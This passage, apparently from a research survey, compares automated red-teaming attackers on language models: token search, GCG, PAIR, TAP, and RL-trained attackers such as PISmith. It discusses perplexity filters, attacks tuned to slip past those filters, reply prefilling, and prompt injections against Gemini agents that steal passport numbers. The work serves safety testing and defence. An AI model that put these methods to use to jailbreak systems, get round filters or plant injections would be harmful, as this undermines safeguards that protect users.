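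On ConvAI2, the version that only chooses messages from the pool has a low result because the pool contained few failures. At the random rate of 1.1%, there were about 1,300, and the algorithm found about 860 of them while testing a sixth of the messages. Most of the advantage over the language models comes from the edits, which find failures outside the pool.

Lee and colleagues found that simply sending the most offensive messages in the pool, without a surrogate, sometimes worked as well as the Bayesian method. Against Marv, a sarcastic chatbot based on GPT-3.5, this succeeded in 85.4% of attempts, compared with 82.8% for the Bayesian method with edits. The classifier reads the message together with the reply, so an offensive message can itself raise the score. When the researchers removed offensive messages from the Bloom pool, the best Bayesian version's success rate against BlenderBot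 fell from 41.2% to 15.6%, still well ahead of the fine-tuned model's 5.4%.

Human raters also judged 500 exchanges from each method on ConvAI2. They found 186 offensive exchanges from the Bayesian method with edits and 48 from each language-model baseline. Of the exchanges the classifier had labelled offensive, the raters agreed on 58% for the Bayesian method and 28% for the fine-tuned model. The Bayesian method's higher success rate therefore did not come from exploiting the classifier more than the other methods did.

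These results are dated. The targets were BlenderBot, GODEL, DialoGPT, two GPT-3.5 chatbots, GPT-3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. The language-model attackers were weak by current standards, and the comparison left out the reinforcement-learning attacker that Perez and colleagues had already built. The query budget also doesn't count the attacker's computing time, which on ConvAI2 was three hours on one GPU without edits and 13 hours with them. The study shows that a surrogate can reduce the number of runs needed when failures cluster by meaning and the score is graded, but it doesn't show whether search beats a modern attacker.

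Later work has kept the surrogate and used a language model to write the inputs. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) fits a Gaussian process in advance to other models' test results, so the search starts with some information about which inputs are hard. It then looks for the most uncertain inputs among those likely to fail. It values an input at *σ*² if *μ* + *βσ* passes the failure threshold and at zero otherwise, where *μ* is the predicted score and *σ* is its standard deviation. A language model uses these inputs as examples for writing a new test on a separately chosen topic, which keeps it from rewriting the same problem.

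Huang and colleagues tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash with 100 runs, and it found failures about two to five times as often as other language-model generators. The failures were errors in mathematics and reasoning, so it is still unclear how much a surrogate helps against a model trained to refuse. *Chatter Attack* (2026) uses a Gaussian process and expected improvement to find prompts that make a model waste computing resources.

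Related work uses surrogates to estimate how often a model fails. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) found that small surrogates that need little compute can choose useful test inputs for larger models. Estimating a failure rate is different from collecting failures, since the inputs that are best for estimating an average may include many that the target handles well.

### Whether unnatural failures matter

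Discrete search finds strings that a fluent attacker would rarely write. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) counted pairs of adjacent tokens in a trillion tokens of text and code. Effective attacks relied heavily on pairs that were rare in this data or absent from it. Some of the rare pairs were typical of Reddit posts or code.

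Such strings can expose failures that no naturally worded prompt would cause. Andriushchenko and colleagues also used random search to look for trojans, which are trigger strings that someone has planted in a model by tampering with its training. Their search won a 2024 competition. A language model that writes plausible prose is unlikely to produce an arbitrary trigger.

Many researchers dismiss these attacks as impractical. No user will type a 20-token string of gibberish by accident, and a developer who spends the whole test budget on such strings may miss failures that thousands of users will meet. A filter can also block text that looks unnatural. Boreiko and colleagues built one from their counts. It measures perplexity, the inverse of the average probability of each token given the one before, over windows of eight tokens:

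perplexity = (∏ 1/*P*(*wₙ* | *wₙ*₋₁))^(1/7)

They set the limit at 38,276, which let through 99.9% of natural text and stopped most of the original GCG and random-search attacks.

The filter worked much less well once the attacker took it into account. Boreiko and colleagues changed the acceptance rule of random search so that it kept a swap only if the swap improved the score and passed the filter. They also limited it to the 100,000 most common token pairs. Across ten open models, its average ASR by goals fell only from 89% to 82%. The failures did not depend on extreme gibberish, even though the first search to find them had produced it. (The study also compares these attacks with language-model attackers under the same limit, which bears on the question of equal cost.)

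GCG's loss covers only the first few words of the reply, yet the rest of the harmful answer usually follows. This suggests that refusal training mostly changed how replies begin and did little to stop the model from continuing a harmful answer. Andriushchenko and colleagues found more direct evidence on several Claude models from 2023 and 2024, whose interface let a user write the start of the reply. By starting the reply with agreement and using a handwritten template, they reported success on all 50 requests without any optimised string, though GPT-4, which judged the replies, wrongly counted several as successes on one model.

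Best-of-N points to the same weakness with text that people can still read. Random capitals and misspellings don't change what a request means, so a model that refused because of the meaning should refuse the altered version too. Ordinary users make typing errors, but they don't send 10,000 versions of one request, as a deliberate attacker can. In a prompt injection, the string may not need to look natural, because the user may never read the document that contains it.

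## Using a language model as the attacker

Language-model attackers differ mainly in how much they learn from the target. The simplest learn nothing, and the most elaborate adjust their weights over tens of thousands of attacks.

### Sampling from a prompt

An attacker model needs only an instruction that states the goal and asks for a request likely to achieve it. The tester samples many requests and tries them all, without using the replies to shape later requests. Perez and colleagues started with this method, using Gopher. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) returned to the idea with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google that writes much better than Gopher.

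Gemma writes 1,000 requests for each of 200 goals from HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests. Running all of them on a commercial model would be slow and expensive, so two small Llama models stand in for the target. Each answers every request five times, and a classifier counts the harmful replies, which gives the request a score from 0 to 10. The 30 highest-scoring requests go to the real target, and the goal counts as achieved if any of them works. Each goal therefore takes 10,000 runs of the stand-ins and 30 of the target.

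This method achieved 99.5% of goals against GPT-4o and 96% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Against GPT-5, it achieved 14% at minimal reasoning effort, 23% at low effort and none at medium effort. At medium effort, the interface rejected most requests with an error before the model produced any output, and Hu and colleagues suspect that a separate filter blocked them. The small Llama models may also be poor stand-ins for GPT-5, in which case the 30 chosen requests were not the best of the 1,000.

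The paper lists results for other attacks alongside its own, but the attacks had different budgets. For example, its figure for Best-of-N matches the one Hughes and colleagues reported after 10,000 samples per request.

The method's strength seems to come mostly from the model that writes the requests. When Hu and colleagues replaced Gemma with Vicuna 13B, a model from 2023, the share of goals achieved against Claude fell from 96% to 30.5%. Replacing their instructions with those from PAIR made almost no difference.

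### Refining an attack and branching

PAIR adds feedback, as in the second marigold run. Before each revision, the attacker model rereads its earlier attempts and the target's replies, so the history grows every round. If an attempt and its reply take 500 tokens, the attacker reads 22,500 tokens of history over ten rounds, while ten independent samples require none.

Hu and colleagues compared independent sampling with PAIR, using Gemma as PAIR's attacker and allowing both methods the same number of attacker calls. Independent sampling achieved 92% of goals against Claude 3.5, while PAIR achieved 28%. When they equalised tokens instead, PAIR fell to 22%. AutoDAN-Turbo, which saves strategies that worked and reuses them on later goals, achieved about 37% under either limit. One possible reason is that a refinement method spends its remaining rounds improving a poor first attempt, while sampling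 starts afresh each time. But equalising attacker calls doesn't equalise compute, because the sampling method also runs its stand-ins ten times for every request it writes.

TAP reduces the dependence on a first idea by refining several lines of attack at once. Suppose it is following three lines, and the attacker model writes four revisions of each, making 12 candidates. A second model discards the candidates that have drifted from the goal, say four of them, before they reach the target. The target answers the other eight, a judge grades the replies, and the search keeps the best three for the next round. Five rounds take 40 runs of the target, instead of the 60 they would take without the early pruning.

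Branching does not always help. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) adapted PAIR and TAP to prompt injection. On InjecAgent, a test in which an injected instruction tries to make an agent take a harmful action, TAP succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 40% of cases and PAIR in 24%. But PAIR did better against Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model fine-tuned to resist injection, averaging 16% to TAP's 11% on 13 sets of question-answering, summarising and similar tasks. TAP relies on accurate grades to decide which branches to prune, and Shi and colleagues had already found that a grader struggled to rank failed injections.

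### Learning which instructions to give

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) leave the attacker model unchanged, as PAIR and TAP do, but train a small network to choose the attacker's instructions. Each instruction combines one of about 50,500 harmful requests with one of 13,300 jailbreak tactics, both drawn from a public collection, which gives some 670 million possible pairs. The attacker model, Mixtral-8x7B, turns each pair it is given into an attack.

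An earlier system, WildTeaming, drew the pairs at random. Here each trial runs as follows.

1. Draw 500 random pairs and compute a short sentence embedding for each.
2. Have the network predict how well each pair will work and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. For each pair, draw a random score from a normal distribution with that mean and spread, and pick the pair with the highest draw.
4. Generate the attack, run the target, judge the reply and update the network.

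The random draw in step 3, known as Thompson sampling, lets the system sometimes choose an uncertain pair over one with a higher predicted score. Suppose the network predicts 0.40 for one pair with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.30 for another with a standard deviation of 0.20. The second pair gets the higher draw about 31% of the time. Lee and colleagues used expected improvement for the same purpose, but their surrogate chose messages to send, whereas this network chooses instructions for a writer. The network has only 2,201 weights, so it can learn from a few thousand results. The system never reuses a pair that has succeeded.

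Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials per target with two settings, one that explores more and one that concentrates on what has worked. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) by number of attempts.

| Target | Random pairs | More exploration | More concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

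The concentrating version found the most failures, but many were variations on the same request. Against Llama-3-70B, its 4,500 successes came from 1,052 different requests. The exploring version had 1,552 successes from 1,321 requests, and random pairing had 876 from 864. A tester who wants to know which requests the target mishandles learns more from the exploring version, even though its ASR is a third as high.

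The network's training also helped against other targets. After training against Mistral-7B, the concentrating version succeeded in 25.4% of attempts against Llama-3-70B, nearly three times the rate of random pairing.

The team then froze the trained network and tested it on all 400 HarmBench goals, with up to 150 attempts per goal. It achieved every goal against Mistral-7B and 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. The figures for rival methods, including 97.6% and 67.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, come from the AutoDAN-Turbo paper. Zymet and colleagues adopted that paper's limit of 150 attempts but did not rerun the rivals. Their result also depended on the 10,000 training trials, which add 25 runs per goal if spread over the 400 goals. The system can only recombine tactics that people have already collected, while AutoDAN-Turbo can develop its own.

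### Learning a whole attack program

*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) has a language model design the entire attack system. GPT-5 writes a program that specifies how to prompt the attacker model, when to consult the judge and how to revise failed attempts. AutoRISE also edits attack programs, but AgenticRed adds competition between designs. In each of ten generations, GPT-5 writes three programs, and the search tests each on 16 goals and selects the best. That program then attempts 50 goals and joins an archive, which GPT-5 reads before designing the next generation. The search attempts 98 goals per generation, or 980 in all, and a single goal may take hundreds of runs.

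These programs used modest attacker models, either Mixtral-8x7B or Qwen3-8B. The best programs achieved 96% of HarmBench goals against Llama-2-7B, 98% against Llama-3-8B and 100% against Qwen3-8B. The better of the two handwritten programs that GPT-5 started from had achieved about 50% against Llama-2-7B. The gains don't seem to come mainly from exploiting the judge's errors, because when five people reviewed 200 of the replies, their majority vote agreed with 91% of the judge's "harmful" verdicts.

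Yuan and colleagues also ran the finished programs on commercial models without further tuning. In the better result for each model, the programs achieved 100% of goals on GPT-5.1, 88% on GPT-5.2 and 48% on Claude Haiku 4.5. They copied the figures for competing systems, such as 75.5% on GPT-5.2 for X-Teaming, from the paper on OpenRT, an open-source testing toolkit.

The number of runs needed per success varied widely. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, the program developed on Llama 2 achieved 48% of goals with 736 runs per success, while the program developed on Qwen3 achieved 44% with only 53. Comparing them by ASR alone would favour the Llama 2 program, even though it needed about 14 times as many runs per success. Against GPT-5.1, the Llama 2 program's extra runs came with a larger gain in ASR. It achieved 100% of goals with 94 runs per success, compared with 70% and 52 runs for the Qwen3 program.

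The designs depend heavily on what GPT-5 already knows. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 as the designer, the new programs were only slightly better than those already in the archive. When the team removed the better handwritten program from the archive, progress stopped after the second generation. The successful designs also resembled one another. In the search against Llama 2, all ten generations used attack templates and genetic operators, which recombine and mutate prompts, and eight included a method for suppressing refusals. All these techniques were already in the research literature. Yuan and colleagues regard this similarity as mode collapse, and it happened without any change to a model's weights.

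### Training the attacker by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does change the weights. Most recent attackers of this kind use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attacks on the same goal. The attacker writes a group of attacks, the target answers each one, and the judge assigns a reward *r*, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each attack then gets an advantage:

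*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. If two of eight attacks succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The training step makes the tokens of the two successful attacks more probable and those of the six failures less probable. A clipping rule limits the incentive to change any token's probability by a large factor in one update. Many versions also include a KL penalty for moving too far from the original model.

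If all eight attacks fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. This is what usually happens against a strong target. If one attack in 1,000 succeeds, for example, only about 0.8% of groups of eight contain a success.

RL-Hammer, a prompt-injection attacker from 2025, trains against two targets at once, one defended and one easy. The easy target provides successes early in training, when the defended one yields almost none. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes a rerun of the method in which an attacker based on Llama-3.1-8B wrote eight attacks for each of 310 goals and repeated this 40 times, for a total of 99,200 attacks. The rerun had no KL penalty to keep the attacker close to its original way of writing. *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes another trained attacker, AutoInject, which performs competitively with RL-Hammer although it assumes less access and a smaller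 query budget.

Yin and colleagues argue that an easy target gives the wrong lessons, because what beats an undefended model may not work on a defended one. Their attacker, PISmith, trains only on the defended target and changes GRPO in two ways. It gives the attacker a bonus for keeping its word choices varied while successes are rare, and it gives those rare successes more weight. If the success rate *m* is below a threshold *τ*, PISmith multiplies the advantage of each success by

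*γ* = 1 + (*γ*_max − 1) × (*τ* − *m*) / *τ*

With a maximum multiplier of 5 and an illustrative threshold of 50%, the multiplier for the group above would be 3. Each success would then count +5.20 instead of +1.73, while each failure would still count −0.58.

The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 100 question-answering examples and tested it against Meta-SecAlign-8B on the same 13 task sets as TAP and PAIR. They retrained RL-Hammer with the same base model and examples.

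| Attacker | ASR, single attempt | ASR, any of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without changes | 5% | 13% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% | 70% |
| PISmith | 87% | 100% |

Both changes matter, but the variety bonus matters more. The single-attempt rate was 57% with the variety bonus alone and 9% with the extra weight on successes alone, because that weight has little effect when the attacker rarely succeeds.

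PISmith's lead is much smaller on easier tests. On InjecAgent, RL-Hammer succeeded in 98% of single attempts against Meta-SecAlign-8B and PISmith in 99%. AgentDojo is harder because the agent must call the right tool with the right details over several steps. PISmith succeeded in only 24% of single attempts there against GPT-5-nano, but reached 52% after training on a wider range of agent tasks. So the low first result reflected the attacker's narrow training at least as much as the target's strength.

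### How training narrows an attacker

An attacker that receives a reward of 1 for every success gets the same reward for repeating a known strategy as for finding a new one. GRPO can even penalise a strategy that works. Suppose half the attacks in a large group use strategy A, which succeeds 30% of the time, and half use strategy B, which succeeds 20% of the time. The mean reward is 0.25, so attacks using A have an average advantage of about +0.12 and attacks using B about −0.12. Training therefore makes B rarer, even though B reveals real failures. As A spreads, the mean rises towards 0.30 and B's average advantage falls towards −0.22. Training can't reinforce a third strategy, even one that would succeed half the time, unless the attacker happens to try it, which becomes less likely as A takes over.

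Two studies from November 2026 followed this process one update at a time. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce a narrowing that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported earlier that year. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini. Before each of its 24 updates, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 goals, and it earned a reward only when an attack succeeded. The target also trained, once after every two attacker updates.

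Tava measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same goal, divided by the same average before training. A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were before training. Three runs ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. In the same runs, the attacker's first-attempt success rate on 26 separate goals rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%, so tracking success alone would have missed the loss of variety.

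In two runs the spread rose well above 1 before falling, and the lasting drop came in the second half of training. The attacks also narrowed differently across runs. Hypothetical framing, in which the attacker presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, accounted for 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. But by the final update its share was 79% in one run and 32% in another, where four strategies remained common. The spread had fallen about equally in both, so the attacks within each strategy must also have become more alike. Longer attacks explain some of the decline, because longer texts tend to have closer embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the runs retained a spread between 0.68 and 0.72.

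Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, then looked for the cause of the reduction in diversity. One condition repeated the original procedure, another kept the target fixed, and a third halved the attacker's learning rate to make each update smaller. The success rates below are per attempt against the untrained target.

| Condition | Spread kept, update 12 | ASR, update 12 | Spread kept, update 24 | ASR, update 24 |
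|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target also trains | 0.89 | 50% | 0.55 | 84% |
| Target fixed | 0.50 | 61% | 0.52 | 67% |
| Target also trains, smaller attacker updates | 1.00 | 16% | 0.71 | 53% |

Smaller updates delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. The attacker showed no clear narrowing at update 12, but it had lost 30% of its spread by update 24. Even the early result is less encouraging than it looks, because the attacker had learned so little by then. Tava also compared the conditions at checkpoints where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded. The attacker had kept 75% of its spread with smaller updates, compared with 93% under the original procedure, though each figure rests on only a few checkpoints.

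Training the target also delayed the narrowing. The target may learn to refuse the attack used most at the time, which forces the attacker to try others for a while. Each round of target training was short, and more training might have had a larger effect.

The narrowing appears to begin with the successful attacks, which were more similar to one another than the attacks as a whole in all 72 updates of the three earlier runs. In the new runs, attacks whose closest earlier match had succeeded worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those whose closest match had failed. Rewarding only success then carries this concentration into the next batch. Under the original procedure, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks in updates 7 to 11, and in 83% to 88% in the last four updates.

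Attacks with other openings still succeeded 52% of the time in the last six updates, compared with 62% for the common opening. But their average advantage in updates 17 to 21 was between −0.12 and −0.18, so training was suppressing attacks that worked about half the time, much as it suppressed strategy B.

This is good evidence that the narrowing occurs, but weaker evidence about its cause. Each condition was run only once, and chance differences between runs were large. The original procedure and the fixed-target condition were identical for the first two updates, but their spreads already differed by 0.16. One classifier judged every attack, without human checks, so some of the favoured attacks may have exploited a quirk of the classifier rather than a weakness of the target. Tava also did not vary the reward, which would directly test whether the reward causes the narrowing. The result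 matters for defence too, because a target trained on such attacks is exposed to fewer kinds of failure.

### Rewarding variety

An obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for producing attacks that differ from earlier ones as well as for succeeding, but it will then optimise whatever measure of difference is used. If the bonus is based on a case-sensitive count of shared words, the attacker can get it by rewriting an old attack in capital letters. If the bonus uses embeddings, adding a paragraph of irrelevant text can move an attack away from earlier ones without changing the strategy.

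Tava's data show that a measure of wording can miss a loss of variety. Attacks on the same goal shared few three-word sequences to begin with, and their average distance on this measure was 0.95 out of a possible 1. The average stayed within a few per cent of that level while a single opening came to dominate the attacks, so a bonus based on it would have stayed close to its maximum throughout.

Embedding distance reflected the narrowing, but it also depends on features unrelated to strategy, such as length. Before any training in Tava's three runs, the shortest third of attack pairs had an average distance of about 0.25 and the longest third about 0.20. An attacker rewarded for embedding distance could therefore increase its reward just by writing shorter attacks.

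Yuan and colleagues used a version of AgenticRed that scores each program by the embedding distance between its successful attacks and earlier ones. The successful attacks spread further apart over the generations, which shows that they differed in meaning, but that difference could come from a new topic or setting rather than a new strategy.

Another option is to change the training examples instead of the reward. Hu and colleagues also trained a version of Jailbreak-Zero on pairs of attacks, one that worked and one that didn't. Against Llama 3.1 8B, training raised ASR by attempts from 21% to 56% but reduced the number of distinct topics among 1,000 successful attacks from 196 to 182. The team then took 5,000 pairs for each kind of harm and repeatedly removed one of the two most similar successes until 2,000 remained. An attacker trained on these covered 346 topics, with an ASR of 52.5%.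 The added variety therefore lowered ASR only slightly here, although the topics are clusters of embeddings, so counting them shows little about how the attacks work.

This filter acts on the data before training and gives no reward, so the attacker cannot increase its reward by exploiting it. The filter can still leave many examples of the same strategy in the data if they are about different topics.

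PISmith's bonus has a different purpose. It depends on entropy, which measures how evenly the attacker spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The entropy is 0.33 if the attacker gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%, and 0.69 if it gives each 50%. Yin and colleagues give the attacker the bonus only while its entropy is below a cap, such as 0.5, and make the bonus larger when few attacks succeed. Without the cap, the bonus could dominate training while successes are rare and lead the attacker to write incoherent text.

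This bonus rewards the attacker for keeping its choice of what to write next uncertain, so it keeps trying alternatives until some of them work. The bonus doesn't depend on how finished attacks differ from one another, so adding capital letters or an irrelevant paragraph to make an attack look different from earlier ones doesn't increase it. But an attacker can vary its words a great deal within one strategy and still stay above the cap. The bonus therefore helps the attacker avoid getting stuck before it has found a good attack, and does much less to stop it settling on one strategy afterwards.

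## Which finds more at equal cost

Which kind of attacker finds more failures depends partly on the target. Random token search did far better than language-model attackers on small open models from 2023 and 2024. Against a Gemini model that Google had trained to resist attacks, a similar search failed almost completely, while a language-model attacker succeeded. Part of the difference also comes from comparisons that gave one attacker a better starting point, a better score to guide it, or more compute.

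### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In a fair comparison, every attacker pursues the same goals against the same target, and one judge scores the results. Many papers don't meet this standard because they copy rivals' figures instead of rerunning the attacks. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports that its evolutionary attacker achieved every goal against 36 models. The paper acknowledges that its figures for competing attacks came from papers with other judges, budgets and model versions, and that the judge guiding its search also decided when the search had succeeded. Its efficiency figures are also hard to compare, because it sets its attacker's median of 24 runs per goal against 10,000 for random search. That number is the upper limit for random search, and many searches end much earlier.

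Attackers should also have the same access to the target, though they may use it differently. In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025), Zhang, Ding and colleagues had the target compare two prompts and used its answers to guide the search. This method needs only the target's text output. On GPT-4.1 mini, it succeeded on 98% of goals with a limit of 200 runs, while a search guided by token probabilities succeeded on 56%. They suspect that pushing the target towards an agreeing first word triggered its defences, while a harmless-looking comparison did not. More access therefore doesn't guarantee a better score for guiding the search.

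The allowed inputs matter because a search over arbitrary strings has far more options than one restricted to natural text. When Boreiko and colleagues set their perplexity filter to pass 99.9% of natural text, random search succeeded on 62% of the first 50 test requests against Llama 2 7B. With a stricter filter that passed 95%, the search struggled to exceed 25%.

Total compute is the hardest condition to equalise, since a run of the target can mean very different amounts of work. Boreiko and colleagues count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps, and include every model that the attack uses. For a model with *d* parameters that processes *k* tokens, the usual estimate is

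FLOPs = 2 × *k* × *d*

Computing a gradient adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. GCG's 500 gradient computations therefore take about as much compute as 1,500 evaluations, less than 1% of the compute for the 256,000 evaluations it also makes.

Suppose a search uses 1.4 × 10¹² FLOPs to score a 100-token input on a target with 7 billion parameters. An attacker model with 50 billion parameters might process 1,400 tokens to read its instructions and write an attack. That would take 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, or 100 times as much, before the target replies. Comparing the two at equal numbers of attempts would therefore heavily favour the language model in this case.

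FLOPs also leave out human work, such as the time someone spent writing a published template by hand. A system that decides which attack to try next uses compute too, and *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) counts this overhead as well as the attacks.

Finally, testers should put similar effort into tuning each attack. A carefully tuned new method will often beat an old one at its default settings, even if the old one would have done as well with the same tuning.

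### Small open models under a fluency limit

Boreiko and colleagues met most of these conditions. They ran five attacks on 300 harmful requests against ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. One judge scored all the replies, every model had the same safety instructions, and every attack had to pass the perplexity filter. They also adapted each attack to the filter, so that none failed merely because it ignored the filter.

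| Attack | What proposes the changes | Limit per request | Average ASR by goals, no filter | Average ASR by goals, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Random token swaps inside a handwritten template | 100,000 steps | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | Gradient-guided token swaps | 500 steps of 512 candidates | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | A genetic algorithm, with a language model rewriting prompts | 100 steps of 64 candidates | 22% | 19% |
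| PAIR | A language model that reads each reply | 20 conversations of three rounds | 13% | 13% |
| Beam search | Tokens drawn from a model's predictions | 40 added tokens | 10% | 10% |

(AutoDAN is an earlier system than AutoDAN-Turbo.)

Random search won by a wide margin here, and they concluded that discrete search clearly outperforms attacks based on language models. The result supports that general conclusion only if the reasons random search won also apply outside this comparison.

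Unequal compute doesn't explain the gap. Each attack had its own stopping rule, so total compute differed. On Llama 2 7B, the median random search took 5.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs with the filter in place. By the rough estimate above, that is enough compute for about 370 attacks written by a language model, while PAIR could make only 60 attempts. But PAIR succeeded on 2% of requests against that model. Even if every attempt had been independent and every request equally difficult, six times as many attempts would have raised this only to about 12%, compared with 63% for random search.

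Judge error doesn't explain the gap between the 82% and 13% success rates either, because the judge erred too rarely to produce it. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 replies by hand and found that the judge missed 18% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others.

The handwritten template is a more serious problem. GCG had no template and reached only 24%, even though it could use gradients and score more candidates than random search. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that a random version of a GCG-style algorithm performed about as well as GCG when the rest of the setup was the same. So the 58-percentage-point gap between random search and GCG can't come from how they pick tokens, and the template is the obvious remaining difference.

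The template alone doesn't explain the attack's success. Zhang and colleagues began with the templates and starting suffixes published with the random-search attack. These succeeded on 8% of goals against Llama 3.1 8B before optimisation and on 100% afterwards. Boreiko and colleagues found that GCG, which searched without a template, succeeded on 10% of requests against the same model before they applied the filter. The two studies used different requests and judges, but their results suggest that the human-written template and the search each achieve little alone and a great deal together. PAIR had no comparable template, and nobody has tested how it would perform if its attacker started from the random-search attack's template.

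PAIR was also a weak representative of language-model attackers. It used Mixtral-8x7B, a 2023 model, to write its attacks, and results can depend heavily on the attacker model. *T-MAP* (2026) describes an evolutionary search in which a language model writes attacks on tool-using agents. When only the attacker model changed, the search's main success measure ranged from 56.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2 to 18.8% with Gemma 4 31B. Some models wrote poorer attacks, and some of the more safety-trained ones refused to write any. The search method mattered too, since three simpler methods reached at most 3.1% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

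PAIR might still have done poorly with a newer attacker, since it did far worse than independent sampling even when Hu and colleagues ran it with Gemma 3. The 13% figure therefore applies to one refinement method with an old attacker, and is weak evidence of what a current language model could find.

The age of the targets also limits the result. The models ranged from Vicuna and Llama 2 to Llama 3.2, and the gap between attacks varied widely among them. On Starling 7B, with the filter in place, GCG succeeded on 56% of requests, AutoDAN on 64% and PAIR on 51%, so random search, at 96%, had a much smaller lead there. Its worst result was 45%, on Gemma 7B. That model quickly gave the agreeing first word a high probability but often refused immediately after it. Random search scored only the first word, so the score could not distinguish such a reply from a real success. A developer could train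 any model to behave like this, and the search would then need a different score.

The study shows that search with a good template can beat PAIR by a large margin when the first word of a reply predicts the rest. It is much weaker evidence for preferring search on a newer target, or in a test that requires something more specific than agreement.

### A target trained against both kinds of attack

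Prompt injection against an agent is such a test, because the attack succeeds only if the agent makes a particular function call with the right contents. Shi and colleagues attacked an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash and then Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google had trained on successful attacks. They used beam search over random tokens, TAP, and actor-critic, in which one language model writes injections and a second suggests improvements. Beam search and actor-critic used the target's probabilities, while TAP used only its output text.

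The table shows results for attempts to steal a passport number through an email or a calendar event. ASR is the share of 500 new conversations in which the best injection worked, and the number in brackets is how many runs it took to find that injection.

| Attack | Scenario | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (black-box) | Email | 99.8% (2,700) | 53.6% (2,160) |
| TAP (black-box) | Calendar | 100% (4,320) | 94.6% (2,160) |
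| Actor-critic (grey-box) | Email | 66.2% (540) | 40.8% (1,560) |
| Actor-critic (grey-box) | Calendar | 96.8% (16,740) | 59.6% (12,480) |
| Beam search (grey-box) | Email | 74.8% (12,519) | 4.2% (12,519) |
| Beam search (grey-box) | Calendar | 98.6% (125,188) | 0% (no success) |

On Gemini 2.5, TAP did much better than beam search despite having less access. It also needed fewer runs. In the email scenario, its best injection took about a sixth as many runs as beam search's.

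The run counts leave out the work of writing the attacks, but that was probably modest. Shi and colleagues tried each injection on a batch of 25 to 50 conversations, so TAP's 2,160 runs tested only about 40 to 90 different injections.

Shi and colleagues think the natural-language attacks still worked partly because Gemini 2.5 is much more capable than Gemini 2.0. They had already noticed that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also follow planted instructions better. The comparison can't isolate the effect of adversarial training, since the two models differ in many other ways.

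The training data included injections from all three methods, and many thousands more that a language model wrote by imitating them. Google trained Gemini on attacks that used the email function and held back the calendar function for testing. TAP's success rate fell by nearly half in the email scenario and hardly at all in the calendar one, while beam search's collapsed in both. One plausible explanation is that Gemini learned to resist strings of random tokens in general, but to recognise planted prose mainly in familiar situations. Planted prose is harder to recognise because it looks much like a legitimate instruction, while a random suffix looks out of place in any email or calendar entry.

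Some string of tokens might still work even though beam search's result was zero. A defence sometimes makes the score that guides the search misleading without removing the weakness. Shi and colleagues suspected this when some attacks optimised on an undefended Gemini 2.0 worked better against a defended version than attacks optimised on the defended version. A tester who gets a zero should therefore also try strings found on a less protected model. In a broader check of this kind, Google tested 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0. They succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, but Shi and colleagues did not break the results down by attack method.

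Defences other than training can change the ranking. Shi and colleagues reran the attacks on Gemini 2.0 in the calendar scenario with each of several such defences in place. When another model paraphrased the retrieved text before Gemini read it, beam search fell to 4.8% and TAP kept 95.2%. Paraphrasing changes the exact tokens that a random suffix depends on but preserves the meaning of an instruction.

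When Gemini instead reviewed the retrieved text and its own planned reply for signs of an injection, beam search succeeded in 66.2% of conversations and TAP in only 26%. Instructions written in prose may be easier for a reviewing model to recognise as an attack. But beam search used about 50,000 runs and TAP only 3,780, so beam search did not win with the same number of runs. Even so, a tester who drops token search because of the Gemini 2.5 result could miss weaknesses in a system with different defences.

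### How much better search can get

Beam search is also unrepresentative of search in general, since its variants ranked near the bottom in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues tested how much white-box search could improve with better design. They gave AI coding agents a library of more than 30 published algorithms, their results, and a script that tested new ones within a fixed number of FLOPs. The agents read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, ran it and used the outcome to plan the next one. These language models designed the search algorithms but did not write the attacks themselves.

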